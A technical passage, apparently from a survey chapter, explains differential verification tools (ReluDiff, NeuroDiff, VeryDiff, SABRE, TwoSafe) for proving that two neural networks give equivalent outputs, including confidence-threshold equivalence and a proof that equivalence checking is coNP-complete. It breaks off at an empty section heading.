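The choice of which input to split makes a large difference. Paulsen and colleagues illustrate this with the function ReLU(5x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂), where x₁ is in [1, 3] and x₂ is in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [4, 17]. Halving the range of x₁ leaves the combined result at [4, 17], because the first neuron is always active and contributes no error. Halving the range of x₂ makes the other two neurons stable in each half and gives [5, 16], which is the exact range.

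To choose which input's range to split, ReluVal works backwards from the output and bounds the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. At an unstable neuron the rate may drop to zero, so the tool extends the bounds to include zero. It then multiplies each input's rate by the width of that input's range and splits the range of the input with the largest product. This finds the input that most affects one network's output, which may not be the one that most affects the difference between two networks.

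ReluDiff subtracts the two networks' gradients before choosing which input's range to split. In one small example, x₁ has a range of width 1.5 and x₂ a range of width 1. The reference network's output changes with x₁ at a rate of 1.1 and with x₂ at a rate of at most 0.5 in size, so ReluVal's rule would split x₁. But the two networks' rates differ by only 0.1 for x₁ and may differ by as much as 1 for x₂, so ReluDiff splits x₂.

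### What ReluDiff proved

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks. In each case, the second network was the reference network with its weights cut from 32 to 16 bits. They posed 842 claims of epsilon-equivalence for the score of one target label, with 30 minutes for each:

| Networks and input regions | Claims | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
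| MNIST digits, every pixel may move by 3 grey levels | 300 | 222 | 47 | 34 |
| MNIST digits, three pixels may take any value | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| Recognizing activities from phone sensors | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total proved | 842 | 745 | 413 | 322 |

All the tools did well when only three pixels could vary, but their results diverged when every input could vary. The activity network takes 561 statistics computed from a phone's motion sensors and has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. ReluDiff proved all 100 claims about it in 29 seconds, while the other two tools proved none.

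On one ACAS Xu property, ReluDiff finished 42 networks in under 50 seconds, while ReluVal took more than six hours. ReluVal examined over 66 million pieces of the input region, compared with about 66,000 for ReluDiff. On average, ReluDiff stopped splitting after about 14 successive halvings, compared with 29 for ReluVal. Each extra level of halving can double the number of pieces, so modestly tighter bounds save a lot of work.

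ReluDiff reached its own limit on the largest digit classifier, which has four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. It proved only 22 of 100 claims when every pixel could change, even though the allowed changes were small relative to the pixel range of 0 to 255.

Cutting weights to 16 bits is also one of the smallest changes anyone could make to a network, so these results come from a case that favors the method. ReluDiff rounds its bounds outward, but Teuber and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that this ignores rounding errors in the networks' own arithmetic, so they left the 16-bit pairs out of their evaluation.

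### Sloping bounds and extra variables

For most unstable neurons, ReluDiff replaces a formula with two fixed numbers, which discards the information about which inputs make the difference large and which make it small. *NEURODIFF* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020), published the same year, reduced this loss with two additions to the method.

One is to use bounds that slope. Suppose the difference d = x − y before a pair of unstable ReLUs lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive. Fixed bounds only tell us that the difference afterwards is between l and u. But it also lies between 0 and d, so the following sloping bounds hold too:

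l(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ max(0, x) − max(0, y) ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l).

At d = u, for example, the bounds are 0 and u, and at d = l they are l and 0. With d = 0.1x, as in the opening example, the difference lies between 0.05x − 0.05 and 0.05x + 0.05. The extreme values are still −0.1 and 0.1, but the bounds now depend on x, and a later layer may cancel part of that dependence. NeuroDiff uses planes as its sloping bounds because the difference after the ReLUs depends on x as well as d. It has tighter planes for special cases.

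NeuroDiff's other addition is a new variable v, which it may introduce to represent the difference between the outputs of an unstable pair of neurons. Suppose v lies in [0, 1] and a later neuron receives it by two routes, once as 3v and once as −v. NeuroDiff can add these to get 2v, which lies in [0, 2]. If it tracked only the intervals, it would subtract [0, 1] from [0, 3] and get the looser bound [−1, 3].

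Paulsen and Wang follow one small network, with two inputs in [−2, 2], through each stage. The second network is again a copy with its weights rounded to whole numbers. Separate bounds put the output difference in [−21.83, 21.12], and ReluDiff narrows this to [−3.11, 2.56]. Sloping bounds give [−1.97, 1.42], and a new variable for one pair of neurons gives [−1.65, 1.18]. But new variables take computing time, and adding them for every unstable pair can make the results worse, so NeuroDiff uses heuristics to decide when to add one. Paulsen and Wang report that, on a benchmark set of 49 networks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times more accurate.

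### Three zonotopes with shared variables

VeryDiff, a tool Teuber and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses zonotopes for differential verification. A zonotope is a star set c + Gα, as in the previous section, whose variables α are constrained only to lie in [−1, 1]. The range of each coordinate is therefore its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute weights in its row of G, which we can compute without solving a linear program.

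A zonotope passes through a weighted sum exactly. At an unstable neuron whose input z ranges over [l, u], it cannot follow the bend, so it encloses max(0, z) in a sloping strip. Both edges of the strip have slope λ = u/(u − l), and a new variable records the position between them. For x in [−1, 1], this gives

max(0, 2.1x) = 1.05x + 0.525 + 0.525α
max(0, 2x) = x + 0.5 + 0.5β,

for some α and β in [−1, 1]. If we subtract one line from the other, the terms in x nearly cancel, but α and β are separate variables and their ranges add up. The result is the interval [−1.05, 1.1], about half as wide as plain intervals gave but still far too wide.

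VeryDiff avoids this by updating a third zonotope for the difference alongside the other two. In the example, it starts from d = 0.1x and encloses the difference after the ReLUs in the strip 0.05x + 0.05γ, whose range is [−0.1, 0.1]. With two copies of max(0, 2x), subtraction would leave 0.5β − 0.5β′, which ranges from −1 to 1, while the difference zonotope stays at zero. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* gives a similar example with two copies of a network with two hidden neurons, and gets the same two results.

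The three zonotopes share the variables that describe the input. Choosing an input therefore selects a part of each zonotope, and these parts contain the reference network's values, the second network's values and the difference between them for that input. With separate variables for each zonotope, VeryDiff could not match the values that belong to the same input.

VeryDiff treats the nine ReLU cases as follows:

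- If both neurons are stable, the new difference is exact, as in the table above.
- If one neuron is off and the other is unstable, the difference is just the unstable neuron's output or its negative. VeryDiff reuses the strip it has already computed for that neuron. The formula is linear, but the strip is an over-approximation.
- If one neuron is on and the other is unstable, VeryDiff keeps the old difference and adds a correction. When the reference neuron is the unstable one, for instance, max(0, x) − y equals (x − y) + max(0, −x), and only the last term needs a strip. The correction is small if x never falls far below zero.
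- If both are unstable, VeryDiff uses a strip that always contains both 0 and x − y.

When the resulting bounds are too loose, VeryDiff halves the region along one input. It chooses that input by considering both how a narrower range could shrink the output bounds directly and how it could make neurons stable, which removes their strips.

For epsilon-equivalence, VeryDiff's lack of a completeness guarantee probably matters less than it seems. The strips shrink with the boxes, so halving the boxes enough times will prove equivalence whenever the largest difference is clearly below ε. The difficult cases are those where the largest difference equals ε or is extremely close to it.

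### VeryDiff against general verifiers

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with two verifiers for single networks, α,β-CROWN and Marabou. At the 2024 international competition for neural network verification, α,β-CROWN was the fastest tool, and Marabou was the fastest of those that run only on CPUs. They gave both verifiers the two networks as a product network. They also compared VeryDiff with the two equivalence tools from the previous section.

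The ACAS Xu benchmark had 306 claims about pruned networks, with ε = 0.05. The MNIST benchmark had 701 claims, with ε = 1, about a classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 5 percent of its neurons removed. Each tool had two minutes per claim.

| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: refuted | MNIST: proved | MNIST: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
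| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | not fully tested | not fully tested |

VeryDiff settled all but three of the ACAS Xu claims. On MNIST it proved twice as many claims as α,β-CROWN but found far fewer counterexamples, and fewer than NNEquiv as well. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN found more because of its built-in attacks, which search for violating inputs before the proof begins. VeryDiff has no such attacks, but adding them should not require changing its bounds. An engineer who expects the networks to disagree would benefit from running an attack first.

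Running all tools on a single processor thread favoured VeryDiff, because α,β-CROWN can use graphics processors, which would presumably let it do more in two minutes. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN was also set to spend 80 percent of its time tightening the bounds of individual neurons. Teuber and colleagues therefore advise caution about the speed-ups they measured there, but they stand by the counts.

To measure how much the third zonotope contributes, they also ran VeryDiff without it. On MNIST, the number of proofs fell from 352 to 23, and the simpler version failed especially on the larger regions. On ACAS Xu, the number fell only from 150 to 149, and the simpler version was slightly faster on the typical claim, so tracking the difference hardly explains VeryDiff's lead there. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so a fast tool can make up for loose bounds by splitting the region many times. This doesn't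 work with MNIST's 784 inputs, where the result depends on how tight the bounds are.

VeryDiff also did better than NeuroDiff. NeuroDiff's program checks only one output, usually the score of the predicted label, so Teuber and colleagues ran both tools on that weaker claim. VeryDiff proved 169 claims to NeuroDiff's 121 on ACAS Xu, and 457 to 410 on MNIST. The narrower margin on MNIST suggests that the benefit there comes more from differential verification itself than from zonotopes.

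Marabou returned 13 counterexamples to claims that every other tool had proved. All 13 were spurious, and Teuber and colleagues reported them to Marabou's developers as a possible bug. Running both networks on a spurious counterexample exposes the error immediately, but an error in a proof of equivalence would be much harder to notice.

### When the weights are far apart

Everything so far depends on W₁ − W₂ being small. For a neuron with 50 inputs, each between 0 and 1, the term (W₁ − W₂)y is at most 0.005 if every weight changes by 0.0000937, but it can reach 24 if every weight changes by 0.48. The next layer then multiplies that difference by its own weights.

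Teuber and colleagues (2021) ran ReluDiff on ACAS Xu networks with shortened weights, which differed from the originals by 9.37 × 10⁻⁵ on average, and it proved equivalence quickly. They then ran it on the retrained networks from their tests of NNEquiv, where the average difference was about 0.48, some 5,000 times larger. ReluDiff was much slower than NNEquiv for tolerances ε of 5 and below, and it timed out on the tighter ones. It could not prove equivalence for ε = 0.05, which NNEquiv had done.

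In that experiment the claim was true, and the retrained networks still behaved like the originals on the region, although their weights had changed. Differential verification relies on similar weights as a sign of similar behaviour, but retraining can make the weights dissimilar while the behaviour stays similar. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer would cause the same problem, because a tool that pairs neurons by position would compare unrelated ones unless somebody restored the order first. The method also needs networks with the same number of layers, although it can pad a narrower layer with neurons that always output zero.

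The method can still prove equivalence after retraining. Teuber and colleagues removed 21 or 51 percent of the weights from MNIST classifiers and then trained them further to recover their accuracy. VeryDiff proved 484 of 3,200 epsilon-equivalence claims about these networks, compared with 106 when it did not track the difference. It also refuted 310, but could not settle the remaining claims, about 2,400, within two minutes.

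The benefit shrinks gradually as the weights of the two networks differ more. Teuber and colleagues measured this on small networks that classify grains of rice, using a claim about labels that the next section explains. When the absolute differences between all corresponding weights added up to less than 20, tracking the difference typically made proofs more than 100 times faster, and in some cases more than 1,000 times. The speed-ups were largest for totals below 100. Networks with four hidden layers gained less than networks with two, partly because more layers mean more changed weights. Teuber and colleagues also suspect that the errors of successive over-approximations build up. They advise anyone who plans to verify equivalence to make networks wider instead of deeper.

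Two networks can also differ in their activation functions. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness*, researchers have since used VeryDiff to compare a network with a version that uses polynomials as activation functions. Such a version can compute on encrypted data.

### Two inputs to one network

Two papers from 2026 use difference bounds for a related problem, global robustness, where the aim is to prove that one network gives close outputs, or the same label, for two inputs that lie close together. In the rule for weighted sums, W₁ equals W₂ and b₁ equals b₂, so only W₁(x − y) remains, and the inputs are the only source of difference.

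VeryDiff's starting point is therefore wrong for this problem. It gives both runs the same input zonotope, which would restrict the proof to pairs of identical inputs. But if the two inputs had entirely separate variables, the tool would lose the fact that they are close. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness* combines the two. For an input that ranges over c ± r, with inputs at most ε apart, the two runs receive

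x = c + (r − ε/2)α + (ε/2)β
y = c + (r − ε/2)α + (ε/2)γ.

The shared variable α moves both inputs together through the region, while β and γ each shift one input slightly and independently. The inputs differ by (ε/2)(β − γ), which ranges exactly from −ε to ε. The tool that uses this method, TwoSafe, builds on VeryDiff's code. It handled networks with one layer of 500 ReLU neurons or six layers of 50. The best earlier tool for this property handled 15 neurons.

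Most verifiers that split on neurons take one neuron in one run and split into the cases where it is on and off. SABRE, the tool from *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), instead takes the difference d between the two runs at a given neuron and splits into the cases d ≤ 0 and d ≥ 0.

NeuroDiff's sloping bounds show why that helps. If d ranges over [−1, 1], the bounds are 1 apart at every value of d, so they enclose an area of 2. If d ≥ 0, the difference after the ReLUs lies between 0 and d, and if d ≤ 0, it lies between d and 0. These two triangles have a combined area of 1, half the original area. In a small example, splitting one neuron bounded the output difference to [−0.15, 0.15], while splitting the corresponding difference bounded it to [−0.067, 0.15].

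SABRE chooses which difference to split by estimating how much each one loosens the final bounds. Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 problems, including some on ACAS Xu, digit, object and traffic-sign networks. SABRE solved more of them than methods that split individual neurons, and took less time. SABRE is not complete, because a triangle still contains values that no pair of inputs produces. Splitting on whether a neuron is on or off removes all the error at that neuron, but may take many more splits to reach a proof.

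Fukuda and colleagues did not test SABRE on pairs of different networks. The triangles would still be valid for such pairs, since the reasoning about two ReLUs doesn't depend on where x and y come from. An equivalence tool could therefore split the same way, but the weighted sums would also contribute the term (W₁ − W₂)y, and splitting on d doesn't directly tighten the bounds on that term.

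## Agreement on the top label and the use of a confidence threshold

A tool that has bounded the difference between two networks' outputs can check ε-equivalence by comparing those bounds with ε. Agreement on the top label is harder to check because it depends on the order of the scores within each network. VeryDiff, the zonotope tool from the previous section, therefore solves a series of linear programs to check it.

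### One linear program for each pair of labels

These programs have the same form as the mixed-integer ones for top-label equivalence, but VeryDiff's zonotopes take the place of the exact encoding. For each ordered pair of labels k and j, Teuber and colleagues maximise

f₂,ⱼ − f₂,ₖ,

which is the second network's preference for j over k, subject to two conditions:

f₁,ₖ ≥ f₁,ₗ + t for every other label l,
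f₁ = f₂ + d.

When t = 0, the first condition means that k is the reference network's top label. The second condition uses the difference bounds through d, the difference zonotope's formula for f₁ − f₂.

If the maximum is zero or less, the second network never scores j above k on an input that the reference network labels k. If this holds for every pair, the networks are top-label equivalent on the region. Programs with the same k differ only in what they maximise, so the solver can start each one from the solution to the previous one.

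A positive maximum may be a false alarm caused by over-approximation, so VeryDiff runs both networks on the input it finds and splits the region if they agree there. The mixed-integer encoding avoids such false alarms but requires a 0/1 variable for every unstable neuron. Each of VeryDiff's programs is quick to solve because it has no such variables.

### Why tight difference bounds rarely help

Let m₁ be the reference network's lead for k over j, m₂ the second network's lead for k over j, and g = m₁ − m₂ the part of the lead that disappears between the two. Then

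m₂ = m₁ − g.

If the reference network chooses k, we know only that m₁ ≥ 0. Suppose the difference bounds limit g to at most 0.01. Then m₁ = 0 and m₂ = −0.01 are still possible, and the label would change. Bounds ten times tighter still allow m₂ = −0.001, which also changes the label. A fixed bound therefore helps only if it rules out every positive g. For the reversed pair, j over k, g changes sign, so the bound must also rule out every negative g.

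Teuber and colleagues had expected tight difference bounds to help with labels. They ran VeryDiff with and without the difference zonotope on claims about digit classifiers, and it did slightly worse with it:

| Second network | Claims | Proved with / without difference tracking | Refuted with / without difference tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned | 1,199 | 885 / 895 | 53 / 74 |
| Pruned and retrained | 2,400 | 1,401 / 1,433 | 131 / 152 |

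Tracking the difference typically made VeryDiff about 25 percent slower on claims that both versions settled. The extra computation also leaves less time for splitting the region.

Teuber and colleagues conclude that this is a fundamental limitation of differential verification, whatever kind of set a tool uses to enclose the values. They argue that if the bounds allow the difference to be negative, which is likely, differential verification cannot help. This is convincing for fixed numerical bounds, but the claim is too strong for zonotope bounds, which depend on the input.

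For example, suppose the reference network takes x in [−1, 1] and gives label A the score ReLU(x) and label B the constant score 0.25. The second network multiplies both scores by 1.1, so the labels always agree, although g for A over B ranges from −0.075 to 0.025. Without difference tracking, VeryDiff encloses ReLU(x) as 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25α in the reference network and as 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25β in the second. At x = −0.5, α = 1 and β = −1, the reference network's scores tie but B leads by 0.55 in the second network, so the analysis cannot rule out a disagreement that never occurs. With difference tracking, the difference zonotope records that the two hidden neurons always have the same output, and the condition f₁ = f₂ + d then forces α = β. B's maximum lead in the second network when the reference network chooses A falls to zero, which proves equivalence without a split.

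Such cases are rare because top-label equivalence is a strict condition. Suppose the reference network's border between k and j runs through the region. The second network must score k higher on one side of that border and j higher on the other. Its scores vary continuously, so the scores for k and j must be equal on the border. Copies and rescaled networks meet this condition, but pruning almost always moves the border a little.

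That leaves regions where the reference network gives the same label throughout, such as a small box around a clearly written digit. Here m₁ stays above zero, and a bound on g could complete the proof. But if the tool can show that the reference network's label is constant, it can usually show this for a similar second network too, without comparing the two. Teuber and colleagues' appendix says more cautiously that differential reasoning "rarely helps" with this property. That fits their measurements better, since tracking the difference made VeryDiff 17 times faster on one claim.

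### Requiring a confident reference network

Difference bounds become useful if the reference network must lead by some positive margin t. Then m₂ is at least t − g, so a bound showing that g is at most t proves that the second network also prefers k. A tighter bound on g allows a smaller t, so the proof covers more inputs.

A margin of, say, 0.6 means little by itself, so Teuber and colleagues derive it from the network's confidence. This is the largest of the probabilities that softmax computes from the scores z₁, …, zₙ:

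softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

The confidence threshold comes from *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024), which deals with global robustness. Taken literally, global robustness requires any two nearby inputs to get the same label. Every network that uses more than one label fails this requirement, because two inputs can lie arbitrarily close together on either side of a border between labels. Athavale and colleagues therefore required two nearby inputs to get the same label only when the network is confident about at least one of them, since confidence should be low near a border.

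Confidence-threshold equivalence exempts inputs on which the reference network's confidence is below a threshold δ, where 0.5 ≤ δ < 1. On every other input in the region, the second network must choose the same label as the reference network. The second network's own confidence doesn't matter.

A linear program cannot contain softmax itself, but a linear condition follows from it. If label i has confidence at least δ, multiplying out the fraction gives

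(1 − δ) exp(zᵢ) ≥ δ × (the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all other labels j).

Every term in that sum is positive, so the inequality still holds if we keep only one of them. Taking logarithms then gives, for each other label j,

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

The margin is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for δ = 0.9 and ln 99 ≈ 4.60 for δ = 0.99. VeryDiff can use the same linear programs as before, with t set to the margin. At δ = 0.5 the margin is zero, and the check is the same as for plain top-label equivalence.

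The formula also allows a proof of epsilon-equivalence to establish confidence-threshold equivalence. Epsilon-equivalent networks choose the same label wherever the reference network's top score leads every other score by at least 2ε. VeryDiff's 352 proofs for pruned digit classifiers used ε = 1, so the required lead is 2, which a confidence of 0.881 guarantees. Each proof therefore also establishes confidence-threshold equivalence on its region for δ = 0.881.

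### How much the linear condition lets through

With two labels, the linear condition is exact. With more, it also admits some inputs whose confidence is below δ, because the derivation keeps only one term of the sum. The worst case is a tie among all the other labels at exactly the required distance. With ten labels and δ = 0.9, each of the nine others then contributes one ninth as much to the softmax sum as the top label does. Together they match it, so the confidence is only 0.5. In general, the lowest confidence that the condition admits is δ/(δ(2 − n) + n − 1) for n labels:

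| Threshold δ | Required lead | Lowest confidence admitted, 5 labels | Lowest confidence admitted, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.692 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.961 | 0.917 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.996 | 0.991 |

This slack can't make a proof wrong, because a proof for δ = 0.9 covers every input with confidence 0.9 and some others. But the tool has to prove more than the claim requires, and it may fail because the networks disagree on an input where the reference network's confidence is only 0.6.

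Athavale and colleagues had used a more complicated approximation, which writes softmax in terms of the sigmoid function and replaces the sigmoid with 35 straight segments. To stay sound, they lowered the threshold by the approximation's largest possible error. For ten labels, this error is 0.51 at every threshold. The linear condition's error is 0.40 at δ = 0.9 and 0.07 at δ = 0.99, and it never exceeds 0.5.

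The condition can be tightened further, because a confidence of at least δ also implies that the top score exceeds the average of the others by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)) + ln(n − 1). For ten labels and δ = 0.9, this margin is 4.39, which excludes the nine-way tie. The added condition is also linear, so a tool could add it to the same programs.

### Particle jets at CERN

Teuber and colleagues tested confidence-threshold equivalence on networks that sort particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, into five classes. They trained four networks with 16 inputs and between 40 and 160 hidden neurons. From these they made 40 smaller networks by removing 10 to 50 percent of the neurons and retraining briefly. They checked each pair of original and smaller networks on five input boxes of different sizes and at eight thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9999999, a total of 1,600 claims, allowing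 ten minutes for each.

Most of the claims were false. VeryDiff found counterexamples to 1,427 of them, which is unsurprising because pruning had made some of the networks much less accurate. The original networks had an accuracy of about 75 percent, but 17 of the 40 pruned networks were below 57 percent even after retraining.

Of the 173 remaining claims, VeryDiff proved 77 and the general verifier α,β-CROWN proved 18. VeryDiff was a median of 324.5 times faster on the claims that both proved, though there were at most 18 of these and α,β-CROWN again ran on a single processor thread. α,β-CROWN proved equivalence at some threshold for only ten of the 40 pairs. VeryDiff reached a lower threshold for seven of these ten and the same one for the other three.

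The slack in the linear condition left only ten claims unsettled. In 62 cases, VeryDiff first found a disagreement where the reference network's confidence was actually below the threshold, but it went on to find a valid counterexample in 52 of them.

Difference tracking explains only a small part of VeryDiff's lead in the number of proofs. VeryDiff proved 77 claims with it and 73 without it, and 70 of these were the same. The seven claims proved only with difference tracking had thresholds from 0.9 to 0.9999, while the three proved only without it had a threshold of 0.9999999.

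The benefit of difference tracking is clearer at useful thresholds. For one network with 10 percent of its neurons removed, it proved agreement at δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without it, the verifier ran out of time after ten minutes, having split the region four times as often and covered only 19 percent of it. At δ = 0.99, difference tracking made one proof 677 times faster. Teuber and colleagues suspect that the benefit peaks between 0.5 and 0.9, because at 0.5 the property becomes plain top-label equivalence, where the difference bounds rarely help.

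They also compared networks that distinguish two varieties of rice, for which the linear condition is exact. For networks that were only pruned, VeryDiff proved 236 of 640 claims with difference tracking and 200 without it. For networks that were pruned and retrained, it proved 347 of 1,152 claims with difference tracking and 339 without it.

### What a very high threshold is worth

Raising the threshold makes a claim easier to prove because it leaves fewer inputs to check. At δ = 0.9999999, the reference network's top output must lead the others by 16.1, and the second network may give any label to inputs with a smaller lead. For the three pairs where α,β-CROWN matched VeryDiff, this was the only threshold that either tool reached. Teuber and colleagues call the guarantee at this threshold "extremely limited".

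In the extreme case, no input in the region reaches the threshold, and the claim is then true for any second network, even one that always gives the same answer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, the 2026 paper that applies VeryDiff's linear condition to pairs of inputs to one network, identifies this as a risk of every property based on confidence. During the proof, its tool, TwoSafe, checks whether the centre of any zonotope is an input that reaches the threshold. It found such an input on every benchmark except the aircraft controller, so the proofs for that network might hold only because no input reaches the threshold.

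One input that reaches the threshold shows that a guarantee isn't empty, but not that it is useful. Counting how many inputs in a test set reach the threshold would be more informative, and it only requires running the reference network. If only 0.1 percent do, the proof covers almost none of the inputs the network handles in practice.

In one example from Athavale and colleagues' study, the threshold had to be very high. They trained a network to predict which criminal defendants will reoffend, and checked whether changing a defendant's recorded ethnicity could change the prediction. At a threshold of 0.99, the tool found a case where it did. At 0.999, the tool took almost three hours to prove that no such case exists. But the network was right only 74 percent of the time, so a prediction it makes with 99.9 percent confidence is either unusual or overconfident.

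### Relying on the reference network's confidence

A network can be wrong even when its confidence is high. If the reference network is right only 80 percent of the time when its confidence is 0.99, a proof at δ = 0.99 is still valid, but both networks make the same mistake in many of the cases it covers. Reading the threshold as a probability of being right therefore overstates the guarantee.

Overconfidence also makes agreement harder to establish at low thresholds. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten changes no labels, but it turns a lead of 0.22 for the top score into 2.2. With two labels, this raises the confidence from 0.55 to 0.9. Inputs close to the border between labels, where a pruned network is most likely to disagree, then count as confident.

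One reply is to calibrate the reference network, so that its confidence matches how often it is right. This makes the threshold more meaningful, but it may not extend the guarantee to new inputs. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all scores by the same number. VeryDiff's proof covers every input where the reference network's top score leads by at least t. If the scores are divided by four, the same inputs have a lead of at least t/4, and a proof at δ = 0.9999999 would become a proof at δ = 0.98. So a guarantee that looks very limited may cover a fair number of inputs if the reference network is badly overconfident.

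Teuber and colleagues also reply that anyone verifying equivalence already trusts the reference network, including its confidence. This is reasonable for the proof, because equivalence only requires the second network to behave like the first, mistakes included. But engineers may have validated only the reference network's labels. That validation gives them no basis for trusting its confidence, which determines which inputs the guarantee excludes.

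The guarantee is also hard to use in practice, because it depends on the confidence of the reference network, which no longer runs once the second network has replaced it. Engineers could avoid this by exchanging the two networks' roles in the linear programs. The proof would then show that whenever the second network is confident, the reference network would have chosen the same label, and the operator could check the second network's confidence for each input.

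*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness* proposes a weaker property for systems that pass uncertain cases to a person. Under this property, a change of label is a violation only if the network is confident in both answers. The linear program needs one more set of conditions, which require the second answer to lead by the margin t as well. The same change would work for two different networks. A violation would then require k to lead by t in the reference network and j to lead by t in the second, so any bound on g below 2t would rule it out. At δ = 0.9, the difference bounds could be twice as loose, 4.39 instead of 2.20.

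In the paper's tests on a jet classifier with 80 hidden neurons, each input could change by up to 0.001. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, TwoSafe could not prove within two hours that a confident label never changes, but it proved in 58 seconds that the label never changes from one confident answer to another.

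## Why deciding equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete

Every tool in the previous sections timed out on some claims, although an algorithm can in principle settle all of them. Bollig proves that such an algorithm exists for a large family of statements about ReLU networks, including top-label equivalence, by translating them into linear real arithmetic. This logic uses sums, inequalities, "for all" and "there is", and an algorithm can decide whether any sentence in it is true. But this can take a long time, because the number of phase combinations can double with each unstable neuron. The theorems below are strong evidence that no method is fast on every pair of networks.

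### NP, coNP and reductions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time on inputs of length n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. In coNP, every "no" answer has such a certificate.

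One problem in NP is 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula such as

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d).

Each bracket is a clause of three literals, which are variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Such a choice is the certificate, since checking it takes one pass through the formula. Finding one may take much longer, because n variables allow 2ⁿ choices.

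A reduction from one problem to another is a fast procedure that turns every instance of the first into an instance of the second with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for the second problem would also solve the first quickly. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, a reduction from 3-SAT to another problem shows that the other problem is NP-hard.

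For two networks, the question in this form is whether the region contains a counterexample to equivalence. If that question is NP-complete, deciding equivalence is coNP-complete, because the two questions always have opposite answers.

### A network that evaluates a formula

The proof starts with the problem of deciding whether a single ReLU network has an input that meets given linear input constraints and whose output meets given linear output constraints. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an SMT solver for this problem and reduced 3-SAT to it.

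Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and give the network one input per variable. The negation of a is 1 − a. A clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (the sum of its three literals)).

A clause equals 0 if all three of its literals are 0, but if one or more are 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause equals 1. The network adds up the clauses, and the output constraint requires the sum to equal the number of clauses.

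Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, build the network for the formula above. The table shows its values on three inputs, with the sum of the literals in each clause followed by the value of the clause:

| Input (a, b, c, d) | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 2 |
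| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 1.5 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | 3 |

The first input satisfies the formula, and the second fails because it makes every literal in the second clause false. The third input is a problem because it reaches the required output of 3 without corresponding to any assignment of true and false. The same would happen with every other formula, including unsatisfiable ones, because a literal and its negation both equal ½ at this input. Linear constraints on the inputs cannot exclude it, since any set they describe that contains 0 and 1 also contains everything in between.

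The network therefore needs a further component for each input x, which forces x to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues used

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

with a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They intended this to hold only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. But at x = ½ both terms are zero, which the constraint allows. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that every x between 0 and 1 passes, so the component excludes nothing. They replaced it with

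ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

and required the result to be exactly zero. The expression equals |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. At x = ½ it is −½, so the third input in the table now fails. Katz and colleagues also repaired their component, in a different way, in a later version of their paper.

With this repair, some input meets all the constraints exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Constructing the network from the formula takes polynomial time, so verifying a single ReLU network is NP-hard.

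### A certificate made of phases

To show that the problem is also in NP, we need a short certificate for every "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues proposed using the input, since anyone can run the network on it and check the constraints, as with a counterexample to equivalence.

This argument has a gap because the inputs are real numbers, and writing one down may take infinitely many digits, or just too many for a fast algorithm to read. The proof would have to show that whenever a suitable input exists, one with a short description also exists, and Katz and colleagues gave no argument for this.

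Sälzer and Lange avoided the gap by using a different certificate, which lists the phase of every ReLU (on or off). Once the phases are fixed, every neuron contributes only linear conditions. Together with the constraints on the inputs and outputs, these form a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. If the program has a solution, the solution contains a suitable input. Conversely, any suitable input puts each neuron in some phase, and a certificate listing those phases passes the check.

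Each phase takes one bit, so the certificate for a pair of ACAS Xu networks is 600 bits long. Checking it means solving one linear program, but finding it might require trying many of the 2⁶⁰⁰ possible lists of phases.

Sälzer and Lange showed in a 2022 paper that the original claim was nevertheless true. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose numerators and denominators are not too long. There is therefore always a suitable input whose description is polynomial in the size of the networks, and this input can serve as the certificate. Its exact fractions may still need more digits than a 32-bit number can hold.

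### Epsilon-equivalence

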